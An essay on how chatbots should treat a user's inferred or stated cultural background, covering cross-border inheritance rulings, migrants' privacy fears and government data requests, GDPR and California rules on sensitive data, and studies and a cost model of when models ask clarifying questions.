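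The Munich appeal court considered such a rule in *Umgehung der geschlechterbezogenen Diskriminierung im Erbrecht über Kollisionsvorschriften* (OLG München, 2020). An Iranian man had left a widow, two sons and a daughter, and most of his property was in Germany. Under a 1929 treaty between Germany and Iran, Iranian law applied because he was an Iranian national. It gave the widow an eighth of the estate, each son 14/40 and the daughter 7/40. A German court certified these shares in 1970, and the Munich court upheld the withdrawal of the certificate in 2020.

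One son wanted the judges to compare his sister's share with what she could have expected under German law. They compared her with her brothers instead and found that she would get half as much as each of them only because of her sex. They suggested a narrow correction in which the widow would keep her eighth under Iranian law and each child would receive 7/24, raising the daughter's share of the estate from 17.5% to about 29%.

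The judges also said that the unequal shares could have stood if the father had clearly wanted them, since he could have achieved the same result with a German will. They found no evidence that he wanted unequal shares. In a will covering his stake in a paper factory, he had treated all three children equally. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (2019), left the same possibility open. Both courts applied national rules rather than Article 35, but their reasoning is easy to apply to Article 35 as well.

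This exception could save the tram driver's choice of Moroccan law. He could have left the same shares in a Belgian will, and his daughter's third is more than the quarter that Belgian law reserves for her. But a will that says only "I choose Moroccan law" doesn't prove that he knew what this would mean for her. If he also wrote down the two-thirds and the one-third, a court would have less reason to doubt that he knew.

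It is hard to predict what a Belgian court would do. In a master's thesis, *Le notaire face au défi de l'exception d'ordre public*, de Briey (2015) explains that Belgian judges have traditionally weighed how serious the foreign rule's effect is and how closely the case is tied to Belgium. They have sometimes accepted the financial effects of a polygamous marriage validly contracted abroad, for example by letting two widows share a survivor's pension, although nobody could contract such a marriage in Belgium. The tram driver has very close ties to Belgium, which counts against the unequal shares. De Briey argues that notaries, not just judges, must apply this test. Other authors disagree, which matters to families whose estates never reach a court.

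A rule that discriminates against nobody can also fail the test. *Protection of Forced Heirs and International Public Policy* (Mangone, 2026) discusses a British man in Germany who chose English law and left everything to a third party, disinheriting his adopted son. He had lived in Germany for more than 50 years, according to *BGH*, a summary of the case by the law firm Oppenhoff. English law guarantees children no fixed share and lets a court provide only for those in financial need. On 29 June 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it. The son could instead rely on German law, which entitles a disinherited child to half the value of what they would have inherited without a will.

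Italian courts have repeatedly taken the opposite view of reserved shares, so they might well have upheld the British man's choice. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2024 that children have no general and unconditional right to inherit from their parents. Mangone finds almost unanimous agreement that discrimination offends public policy, and writes that Italian courts may never apply a foreign law that discriminates. This position gives the father's wishes less weight than the Munich judges gave them.

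### How far a chatbot can follow the courts

An AI system inferring a user's background is like a court working out where a person lived. A person's choice of law is like a user's answer when asked which customs to follow. Public policy can override both, and concern for a user's safety should similarly override the system's guess about the user's customs, or even the user's stated preference for following them.

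But when a court makes this inference, the judges have to give reasons, and the heirs can dispute the facts or appeal. A user whose chatbot infers a country from the language of the question without saying so gets neither reasons nor an appeal. The choice of law is also only partly like asking a user, because nobody asks the tram driver to choose. If he never makes a will, Belgian law applies by default, and he may die without knowing that he had an option. Lothar's officials, who were supposed to go and ask people, were closer to a chatbot that asks its user a question.

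The judges in Munich removed one result of Iranian law and left the rest in place, and this narrow correction may be the most useful thing for a chatbot to copy. If a young woman's family is pressing her to marry, a chatbot can likewise refuse to treat the marriage as her duty and still help her write to her grandmother in the form her family expects.

Unlike a chatbot, a court must apply one law, because the son and the daughter can't divide the same €300,000 by two sets of shares, and its decision binds both of them. The Court of Justice insisted on a single residence for this reason. A chatbot doesn't divide the estate, so if the tram driver asks it for advice, it can set out the Belgian and Moroccan results side by side, mention the flat in Tangier, and leave the decision to him.

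Neither the chatbot's answer nor anything he tells it is legally binding. His statement "I'd prefer Moroccan law" has no legal effect until he puts that choice in a valid will. Anyone advising him on the will still has to consider what a court might do later. *Public policy*, part of a training course for lawyers and notaries, tells professionals who advise on a choice of law to check that choice against the public policy of the country that will settle the estate.

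After his death, his daughter instead needs to know which of the two possible laws applies. To work that out, a chatbot would have to ask her where her father lived, which nationalities he held and whether he left a will. It would not need to know which culture she considers her own.

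## What migrants risk when their background is disclosed or inferred

Whether a chatbot asks about a user's background or guesses it, a company may end up with a record of it, and some migrants worry about who could read that record. A foreign student whose visa is up for renewal may hesitate to tell a chatbot where she lives and which nationalities she holds, though the tram driver's daughter could safely give the same details about her father.

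For *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI*, Nourian and colleagues surveyed 60 students, most of them postgraduates with good English. They also interviewed 14 students, 12 of whom had taken the survey. Fifty-six of the 60 survey respondents had used conversational AI to help them adapt to life in the United States. Of these, 86% used it for academic work, 86% for practical matters such as visa forms, and 82% for social and cultural questions such as etiquette. Only 20% used it for stress, loneliness or homesickness.

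Social, cultural and language difficulties were the most common source of stress, but the students were least satisfied with AI's help in this area, rating it 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for academic help. The differences in satisfaction could be due to chance, but the students also rated social and cultural help as less useful than academic help (3.80 against 4.27), and that difference was statistically significant.

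### Two fears and a convenience

One interviewee, a student from India, wondered about the personal information she typed: "will ICE get it?" She imagined officers from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) coming to send her home. She also asked whether her family in India could read her chats, and worried that the chats might go against expectations at home or that people there would misread them. Yet she had also said that a chatbot felt safer than a person because it didn't know her family or friends.

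She therefore avoided long or personal conversations with AI. Other interviewees also kept sensitive subjects out of their chats, and some worried that professors or university staff might see what they wrote. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common such fears are, but they show that fear can change what a person is willing to tell a chatbot, whether or not the danger is real.

Others were glad that the chatbot remembered them. One stayed with ChatGPT "because it has my history", so she didn't have to explain her situation again. Another wanted a tool that would keep track of her taxes, studies and immigration status.

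One student proposed running such a tool on the university's own computers, so that nothing would reach OpenAI. But the university would then hold the chats, and some of the students feared university staff. American universities also have to report foreign students' enrolment to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. Another student suggested a warning that appears while the user is typing something sensitive, which would at least come before the disclosure.

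### What governments have asked for

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data. The table takes these counts from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its report for late 2025 and, for the newest figures, its *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations or files | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
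| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Agencies can use a subpoena to demand account details, which include a user's name, email address and payment information. To get conversations, they use legal orders such as search warrants. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations or files, affecting 84 accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one account in ten million.

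The table excludes American national security requests because the government lets companies report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives much smaller numbers for the same half-year. The company received two requests for conversations and disclosed data in response to both. It also received 20 requests for account details and disclosed data in response to seven.

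Requests are rare but rising quickly. The counts don't include which agencies made the requests or why, so they don't show how many concerned immigration.

One case bears directly on the student's question about ICE. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first federal search warrant for OpenAI user data to become public, which Thomas Brewster had reported in Forbes. Investigators were looking for the administrator of several child-abuse websites. He had told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT, including specific prompts, and the government asked OpenAI to identify who had typed them. According to heise online's *Precedent*, the agent worked for Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE.

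A branch of ICE has obtained ChatGPT data to catch a suspected criminal, but neither that case nor the company figures show ICE using a chatbot conversation to deport anyone.

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because it sought one user who had entered one specific prompt. The worry is that later warrants could use a prompt to identify many people, such as everyone in a city who had typed a question about overstaying a student visa. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court to resist a warrant based on lawful protest or a lack of legal immigration status. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026, limits disclosure to emergencies and to valid legal demands that are consistent with international human rights norms, but how OpenAI would apply it to an immigration case is not yet known.

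There is firmer evidence that immigration authorities seek other kinds of online data. The EFF, an American digital rights group, keeps a list of demands that DHS has made to technology companies since 2025. It includes two international students who attended pro-Palestinian protests. The authorities withdrew two subpoenas about one of them, Momodou Taal. Google gave ICE data about the other, Amandla Thomas-Johnson, in May 2025. According to *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026), the New York Times counted hundreds of such subpoenas about accounts that track or criticise ICE over several months.

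These were mostly *administrative subpoenas*, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval, typically to get basic account details. The agency can already read a public post, so those details are enough to identify its author. With a chatbot, the sensitive part is the conversation itself, and under OpenAI's categories an agency would need something like a search warrant to get it. That gives the student from India more protection than someone who criticises ICE on Instagram, though a judge can still approve a warrant.

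Prosecutors and private litigants also use chatbot histories. The Washington Post found at least 12 court cases in two years that drew on them (Racovsky, 2026, *ChatGPT como testigo*).

What an agency can get depends partly on what a company keeps and whether the company can link it to a user. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI companies may hold inferences about users as well as the users' own words, and that AI agents with access to email or a browser can reach far more. Pfefferkorn gives the example of Google, which stopped storing the location history of Android phones after police made heavy use of warrants for it.

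### Relatives and other readers

Less evidence supports the student's second fear, about her family. A parent in India can't get her chats just by writing to OpenAI and asking. OpenAI (2026) does accept requests from parties to civil lawsuits, and promises to notify users, where the law allows, before disclosing anything. A relative could conceivably make such a request in a divorce or inheritance dispute.

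A shared laptop is probably a more realistic danger. If the student uses the family's computer during the holidays and stays logged in, her brother can read all her conversations without taking legal action. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could also mention her boyfriend while her mother is reading a recipe over her shoulder.

Strangers may also read her chats. Constantin reported in September 2026 that OpenAI pays contractors to read ChatGPT conversations (*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The contractors are unlikely to know her aunts, but she may not have expected any human readers.

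### Working out where someone comes from

A user who doesn't mention her background may still reveal it. In 2023, Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer Reddit users' personal details, such as location, income and sex, from their comments. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of them right on its first guess. In one example, the model infers that a commuter lives in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions.

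In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, crowds before Maghrib and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The place name, the price and the tea point to Qatar. Maghrib is the Muslim sunset prayer, so a model might also infer the writer's religion. That inference could be wrong, because people of other faiths in the Gulf also hear the call to prayer and can use it to tell the time.

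*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such guesses on a larger scale. Three methods running on GPT-4o inferred the birthplace of invented users with 92% to 100% success. However, the test counted a correct but broader region as a success, and invented profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones. Unlike most cultural tests, it treated birthplace and current location as separate facts, so the methods could in principle recognise that a person had moved.

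Language models can guess a person's ethnicity fairly accurately from a name alone. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) compared models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina gave when they registered. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods. Anyone with a list of names can now make such guesses cheaply, without special training data.

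The most relevant evidence comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), which used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which users directly stated facts such as their age, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to guess each user's country from the rest. It scored 0.86 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Most of the information it needed was in the first 5% of a user's history.

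The model misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British. Its explanations showed that it tended to take fluent English as a sign that someone was American and technical skill as a sign that they were Western. Zaman and Garimella conclude that a model exposes the backgrounds of people who fit its assumptions and misidentifies those who don't.

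An incorrect inference about a migrant can still expose private information. Suppose a model reads the chats of the bus driver from Lahore who lives in Hamburg and concludes that he is in Pakistan. This study recorded users' country of residence, so the guess would count as wrong. It would still reveal where he came from, which he may have wanted to keep private.

### When a guess becomes a memory

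A chatbot's guess about a user outlasts the conversation if the chatbot saves it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT had also saved over 95% of its entries about users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan without being asked.

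OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts such as race, religion or health unless the user asks. But Dash and colleagues found that 7% of saved entries contained the kinds of data that European law protects most strictly, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Health was the most common subject. These shares are approximate because another model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

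Most entries closely followed what users had written, but when the researchers checked them against users' full histories, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from files the researchers couldn't see. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That error is harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn a question about Ramadan opening hours into "user is Muslim", even if the person asking is a Catholic meeting a colleague for dinner.

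Zaman and Hoque describe a similar change in health data, where temporary symptoms became lasting diagnoses. An entry such as "new to Germany" could also stay on file long after it stopped being true.

Both studies examined entries that were saved separately. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "Dreaming", which combines information from many conversations in the background. This might correct out-of-date facts more often, but it could also make it harder for the nurse to find out which remark led to a conclusion.

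A stored trait can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts with typically Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, without ever naming a party. When they later asked about other topics in new chats, the Republican account got more answers that mentioned the economy and local matters, while the Democratic account got more that mentioned democracy and global matters. The study used only a few accounts and eight questions, but it suggests how a stored note such as "user is Muslim" might affect advice about a job or a holiday.

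A user who wants to avoid being profiled also can't easily predict which remarks ChatGPT will save. Repeating a set of opinions ten times produced no saved entry. After a longer discussion of abortion, ChatGPT saved the user's view, and then saved two further opinions the first time the user stated them.

Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users and offers to reword a request so that it no longer describes them. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. The bus driver could do this himself by asking under what conditions the European Council for Fatwa and Research permits a mortgage, without saying he is Muslim. The answer would be nearly as useful to him, because it depends on the Council's conditions. Rewording works less well for the nurse's daughter, whose question about her mother makes no sense unless she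 mentions her family.

### What European law protects

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship. It covers the nurse and the bus driver in Hamburg, but normally not the students in the United States. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing *special category data* unless one of ten exceptions applies. These data include anything revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, as well as data about health and sexual orientation. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation does with data, including collecting, using and storing it.

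Data can fall under Article 9 of the GDPR even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests (C-184/20). An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court held that Article 9 applied. By the same reasoning, a request for halal butchers could count as data about religion.

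In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of its users (C-252/21), the Court added that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A chatbot company that records the Catholic as Muslim therefore can't defend the entry on the ground that it is wrong.

Neither ruling sets a clear limit. Taken literally, this reasoning might cover almost any customer list, because so many surnames suggest an ethnic origin.

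Article 9 does not list nationality, so a statement such as "I have an Indian passport" is personal data but not automatically special category data. *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15), a 2017 discrimination case, involved a Danish lender that had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra identification. The Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors, such as language, religion and traditions. The case concerned a different area of law, but it suggests how courts might treat a chatbot. The nurse's passport alone would probably fall outside Article 9, but her passport, surname, Hindi messages and questions about Diwali could together reveal her ethnic origin and religion.

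For a chatbot company, the most obvious exception in Article 9 is *explicit consent*. The user must agree freely and in an express statement, for a specific purpose, after being told what will happen. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove that the user agreed. A general acceptance of the terms of service is unlikely to be enough. Another exception covers facts that people have clearly made public themselves, but sharing a fact in a private chat does not make it public. A company can often process ordinary personal data because it needs the data to provide a service the customer requested, but Article 9 has no equivalent exception.

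### One answer and one stored fact

Suppose the bus driver writes, "I'm Muslim. May I take out a mortgage?" The chatbot can't answer properly without taking his religion into account, and he obviously wants it to do so. But on a strict reading of Article 9, the company would need his explicit consent before its system used the first sentence, and he hasn't formally given it. That would be an odd result, because it would hinder the very people who ask for religious advice. The request itself arguably expresses consent to an answer, but whether that argument would succeed is unsettled. The Lithuanian and Meta cases concerned published declarations and tracking, not facts that someone volunteers to get help.

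The company's position is weaker if the driver asks only for a dinner recipe and the chatbot guesses his religion from his name and leaves out pork. He never mentioned his religion, so it is hard to argue that he agreed to its use. It is less clear whether the company has processed special category data if the guess exists only for a few seconds, as a pattern of numbers inside the model. Researchers can sometimes read such patterns, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with their probes, but the company may never do so. The chatbot can avoid the issue by asking whether there is anything he doesn't eat, because he can answer "pork" without giving a reason.

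Storing "user is Muslim" is a much clearer case. The entry records an identifiable person's religious belief, the company keeps it, and later answers may depend on it. His question about a mortgage doesn't show that he agreed to this. The chatbot could ask, "Shall I remember that you're Muslim and take it into account in future answers? You can delete this at any time." If he says yes, the company has a good argument that he gave explicit consent, provided that it also tells him who can see the entry and that he gets the same service if he refuses.

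Article 9 would still apply if the entry were reworded as "prefers halal food", given the Lithuanian ruling. "Doesn't eat pork" reveals less, because people avoid pork for many reasons, but it could still fall under Article 9 when combined with his name and his questions about prayer times.

He also has the right to get a copy of whatever the company stores about him, to have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, to have entries deleted. Dash and colleagues relied on ChatGPT data that their participants had obtained through the right to a copy. But a user won't think to correct an entry unless he knows or suspects that it exists.

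### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religious beliefs, political opinions and some other characteristics. *Biometric data* come from technical analysis of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face scan. The ban doesn't cover the cases above, because a surname or a typed question about Ramadan is not biometric. How it applies to voice conversations is less certain. A system that analysed the sound of the nurse's voice to infer her race could fall under the ban, but one that only transcribed her speech and read the words probably would not.

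The European Commission has proposed loosening the GDPR's rules on sensitive data for AI in its *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to several digital laws. A draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited most of Article 9's protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that limit from the proposal it published later that month.

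The published version instead contains a new exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from affecting the system's output. The exception seems designed for sensitive facts that end up in training data by accident. It would poorly suit a memory feature that saves a user's religion so that it can affect later answers. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments both agree to it.

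### California's different approach

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, protects some of the same facts differently. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts racial or ethnic origin and religious beliefs as sensitive. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, it also lists citizenship and immigration status, which makes it more relevant to a student worried about a visa.

The protection itself is weaker in California, however. A European company needs an exception before it uses sensitive data at all, while a Californian one can generally use the data until the consumer tells it to stop. The consumer can limit that use only if the company handles the data to infer characteristics about the person. A chatbot company might argue that it reads a message about a visa only to answer it, but that would be hard to argue about a memory feature that records "user is on a student visa".

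Neither law blocks every government demand. California's law lets companies comply with subpoenas and court orders, and the GDPR allows disclosures that European or national law requires. If the student from India lived in Los Angeles, she could tell a company to limit its use of her immigration status, but a valid warrant could still force the company to hand over whatever it had kept.

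## Choosing between inferring, asking and ignoring

Revealing their background can put users at risk, so a chatbot deciding whether to ask about it should weigh that risk against the harm a wrong guess would do. A rough calculation makes the two easier to compare, though it can't settle every kind of question.

### What a wrong guess costs

Let *p* be the chance that the system's best guess at the reference point is right for this question, and *L* the loss to the user if it is wrong. Answering a question takes effort, *a*, and revealing the answer has a cost, *d*. Reading a longer, scoped answer costs *s*. Some users won't notice that a scoped answer names the wrong country, so let *r* be the share of *L* that remains when it does. The expected costs are then:

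guessing = (1 − p) × L

asking = a + d

scoped answer = s + (1 − p) × r × L

The expected loss from ignoring the user's background is calculated the same way as the loss from guessing, except that *p* is now the chance that the model's default fits the user. That chance is high for a user in Ohio and low for the nurse in Hamburg.

The numbers in this table are invented. One unit is the bother of answering one easy question.

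| Question | p | L | a + d | s | r | Guessing | Asking | Scoped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Wedding gift | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Ageing parent | 0.5 | 500 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 250 | 10 | 128 |

In the first row, a chatbot receives the Hamburg cook's question about unemployment insurance in Chinese and guesses that he lives in China. If nine in ten people who ask this in Chinese do live there (*p* = 0.9), the expected loss from guessing is still ten times that from asking, because a missed claim is so expensive. Guessing becomes better than asking only if *p* rises above 0.99. An answer that begins "In China, ..." does nearly as well as a question.

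The result changes if the user is afraid to answer. If *d* were 30 instead of 1, as it might be for a student whose visa is about to expire, the penalty for asking would be 31. The penalty for a scoped answer would still be only 2.2, because she can read a named country's rules without confirming that she lives there.

For the wedding, the chatbot guesses that the family expects the Indian custom. Describing both customs is slightly better than asking who is organising the wedding, but asking would be better if the nurse found the longer answer twice as tiresome. The choice between those two hardly matters here, and either is better than a silent guess. A silent guess is best when the stakes are very low, such as when deciding whether to spell "colour" with a *u*.

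This is a simple case of a standard idea in decision theory, the *value of information*. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question *q*, given the conversation so far, *h*, as:

V(q | h) = E[ max E[U(y) | h, q, o] ] − max E[U(y) | h]

Here *o* is the user's reply, *y* is what the system produces and *U(y)* is how useful that is to the user. E is an average over what the system doesn't know, and "max" means that the system picks the best *y*. The first term is the expected usefulness if the system asks and then acts on the reply, and the second is the expected usefulness if it acts at once. For the cook, acting at once is worth −(1 − p)L on average, and acting on a clear reply is worth 0. The question is therefore worth (1 − p)L, or 20. This is more than the 2 subtracted for asking, so the chatbot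 should ask.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The figure of 0.9 is an average over everyone who asks in Chinese. For the cook, the guess is wrong every time. This makes no difference when the loss is large, because under the formula the system should ask anyway. But for a minor question, such as which days the banks are closed, the system would go on guessing. The average loss would be low, but nearly all of it would fall on people who had moved, who would keep getting wrong answers.

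The ageing-parent row has a deeper problem, which undermines its apparent conclusion that the chatbot should ask the nurse which community's norms to apply before advising her on bringing her mother to Hamburg. *p* is supposed to be the chance that a guess is right, but here there is no correct answer to guess. Her brothers in Delhi expect one thing of a daughter, her colleagues in Hamburg would expect another, and both communities have a claim on her. If the chatbot assumed Indian norms, it would not be wrong in the way that Chinese insurance rules are wrong for the cook, and no further fact about her upbringing would prove it right.

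Giving each community its own loss would not repair the formula, because weighing those losses against each other is the decision the user is asking for help with. Following only the German expectations might lead to quarrels with her brothers, a loss of *x*, and following only the Indian ones might deprive her of sleep and freedom, a loss of *y*. The chatbot would recommend the option with the smaller loss. The formula also includes only the user's losses, although her mother would bear part of either one.

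Asking doesn't fix the calculation either, because *a + d* is accurate only if the reply settles the matter. Most researchers who study clarifying questions assume that it does. M R and colleagues trained their assistant on image descriptions with some details removed, and rewarded it for recovering those details. In their experiment with people, participants could see the target picture throughout. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often delegate tasks while their preferences are uncertain or still changing. The nurse, too, has no settled preference to report.

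Part of the nurse's question still fits the formula. Once the chatbot knows that she lives in Hamburg, it can answer the part about her mother's residence permit without guessing. It can also ask her, "What would happen if your mother stayed in Delhi?" That question is meant to help the nurse think, and she could answer it without revealing which community she belongs to.

### "Where do you work?" and "What is your background?"

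The risk of asking depends heavily on the question. If the chatbot asks about the cook's situation, with "Where do you work?", his reply, "Hamburg", settles which country's insurance rules apply. He might answer a question about his identity, such as "What is your background?", with "I'm Chinese". That is true but doesn't answer his insurance question, and it may make the chatbot more confident in the wrong country's law. An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by learning something new, but a model can do worse if it gives the new fact too much weight.

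The same is true of smaller questions. The chatbot only needs to ask whether the oven dial shows Celsius or Fahrenheit to give the woman from Pune the right cake temperature. The nurse can more easily say who will open the envelope than which culture she belongs to, and the first answer is more useful.

Asking about a user's situation usually reveals less about them than asking which communities they belong to. A user who says they live in Hamburg could be any of nearly two million people, but far fewer of those people are Hindus from Delhi.

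Asking about a user's situation rather than their identity is only a rule of thumb. Answering a situational question like "Are you in Germany legally?" could be far more dangerous than naming a religion. Some requests, such as those about visas or prayer, also require the chatbot to know something about the user's identity, though the user has usually raised the subject already. The chatbot can explain why it is asking, as in "The rule depends on your nationality. Which passports do you have?" The user can then judge whether the advice is worth disclosing the information.

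No experiment seems to have compared how people react to questions about their situation with how they react to questions about their background. Researchers could easily run one by asking some migrants the first kind of question and others the second, giving everyone the same advice, and counting how many in each group answered, left or were offended.

### Whether models ask

People often leave out the details that would settle the reference point. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected the questions that three junior researchers put to a *deep research agent*, an AI system that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. In 176 cases, the researchers had to add information before they got a satisfactory report. In 45% of these, their first attempt had left out the question's scope, such as its time, place, population or field.

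Language models rarely ask for missing information, even when they can tell that something is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable interpretation. One of these was about the start date of a television series that was broadcast at different times in the United States and Britain. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when the models simply had to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of the ambiguous cases. They asked even less when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages.

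Those models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, but Wen and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.4. They took questions from three collections used to test research agents and removed the scope from each. GPT-5.4, equipped with search tools, asked for the missing scope in 1.7% of its runs on one collection and never on the other two. It stated an assumption in 5% to 43% of runs, depending on the collection, and in the remaining runs showed no sign of having detected the gap. When the researchers also removed technical terms and preferences, it asked more often, in about 13% to 18% of runs. The model apparently detected the problem more easily when a question was very vague than when it lacked only a place. A question about unemployment insurance that doesn't name a country lacks only a place, and it reads like a normal question.

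The reports often answered a different question, and readers had little warning because the citations supported the claims about as well as before. In one case, a user wanted to know the benefits and risks of inhaling a certain drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, one agent's report was mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Similarly, a migrant could get an accurate, well-referenced report on the wrong country's pensions.

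This study also gives some reason for caution about scoped answers. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have stated assumptions mostly in the harder cases, where any guess was likely to be wrong. The experiment also had no second turn for a user to correct the assumption, but it does show that *r*, the share of the loss that remains, could be large for someone who doesn't read the first line or can't start again.

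### Needless questions

Making models ask more often would not necessarily make them ask well. Su and Cardie found that most models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so a model that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would ask many people needless questions. *LHAW* (2026) tested AI agents on long tasks with details removed, which the agents could ask for. An AI judge decided that GPT-5.2 had asked for too much clarification in 38% of the runs in which the model asked anything. Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, in 31%.

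Asking more questions doesn't reliably lead to better work. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew, partly because irrelevant replies distracted the model. The researchers trained a model to prefer questions that mattered to the task and that the user could answer. It succeeded about as often as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions rather than 5.1. Choosing questions the user can answer is especially important with newcomers.

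M R and colleagues observed how people respond to better questions. Each of 76 participants described six pictures to an assistant, answered its questions for as long as they liked, and received an image based on the conversation. The assistant used a model trained to ask useful questions for half of the pictures, and the same model without that training for the other half. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and the resulting images were closer to the target. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, but each picture took about seven minutes instead of nine.

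The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. If so, a few good questions may annoy users less than one would expect from the number of questions. But the experiment did not measure annoyance, and the participants were paid by the hour and could expect a bonus for good results. They were also describing somebody else's photograph, and people who willingly answer questions about a photograph may still resent being asked where their parents were born.

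### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which include "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This rule covers both asking and giving answers scoped to stated assumptions, but it doesn't define "when appropriate", which is the difficult part.

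The October 2025 version goes a little further for systems that take actions. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask where appropriate. The same test works for advice. The chatbot should ask the cook which country applies because the answer depends on it, but it doesn't need to ask before explaining how to boil an egg.

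The February 2025 list classes the rule on clarifying questions as a *guideline*, the Spec's lowest level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can override guidelines implicitly but must be explicit to change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. If the rule is still a guideline, a company that tells its chatbot to give only one answer may turn off the clarifying questions and stated assumptions without thinking about either. The same instruction greatly changed the English answers in the audit of legal questions.

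OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* advertise GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth" and an update to GPT-5.3 Instant as having fewer unnecessary caveats. Most users probably welcome both changes, but training a model to avoid back-and-forth and caveats may also discourage it from asking "Which country?" or from starting an answer with "In Germany". However, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan before it answers, and the user can correct the plan while the model is working. If the plan names a country, it shows the user where the answer will apply, as a scoped answer would, but before the model writes the answer.

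OpenAI last announced changes to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The summary mentions topics such as teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, but not location, inferred traits or culture.

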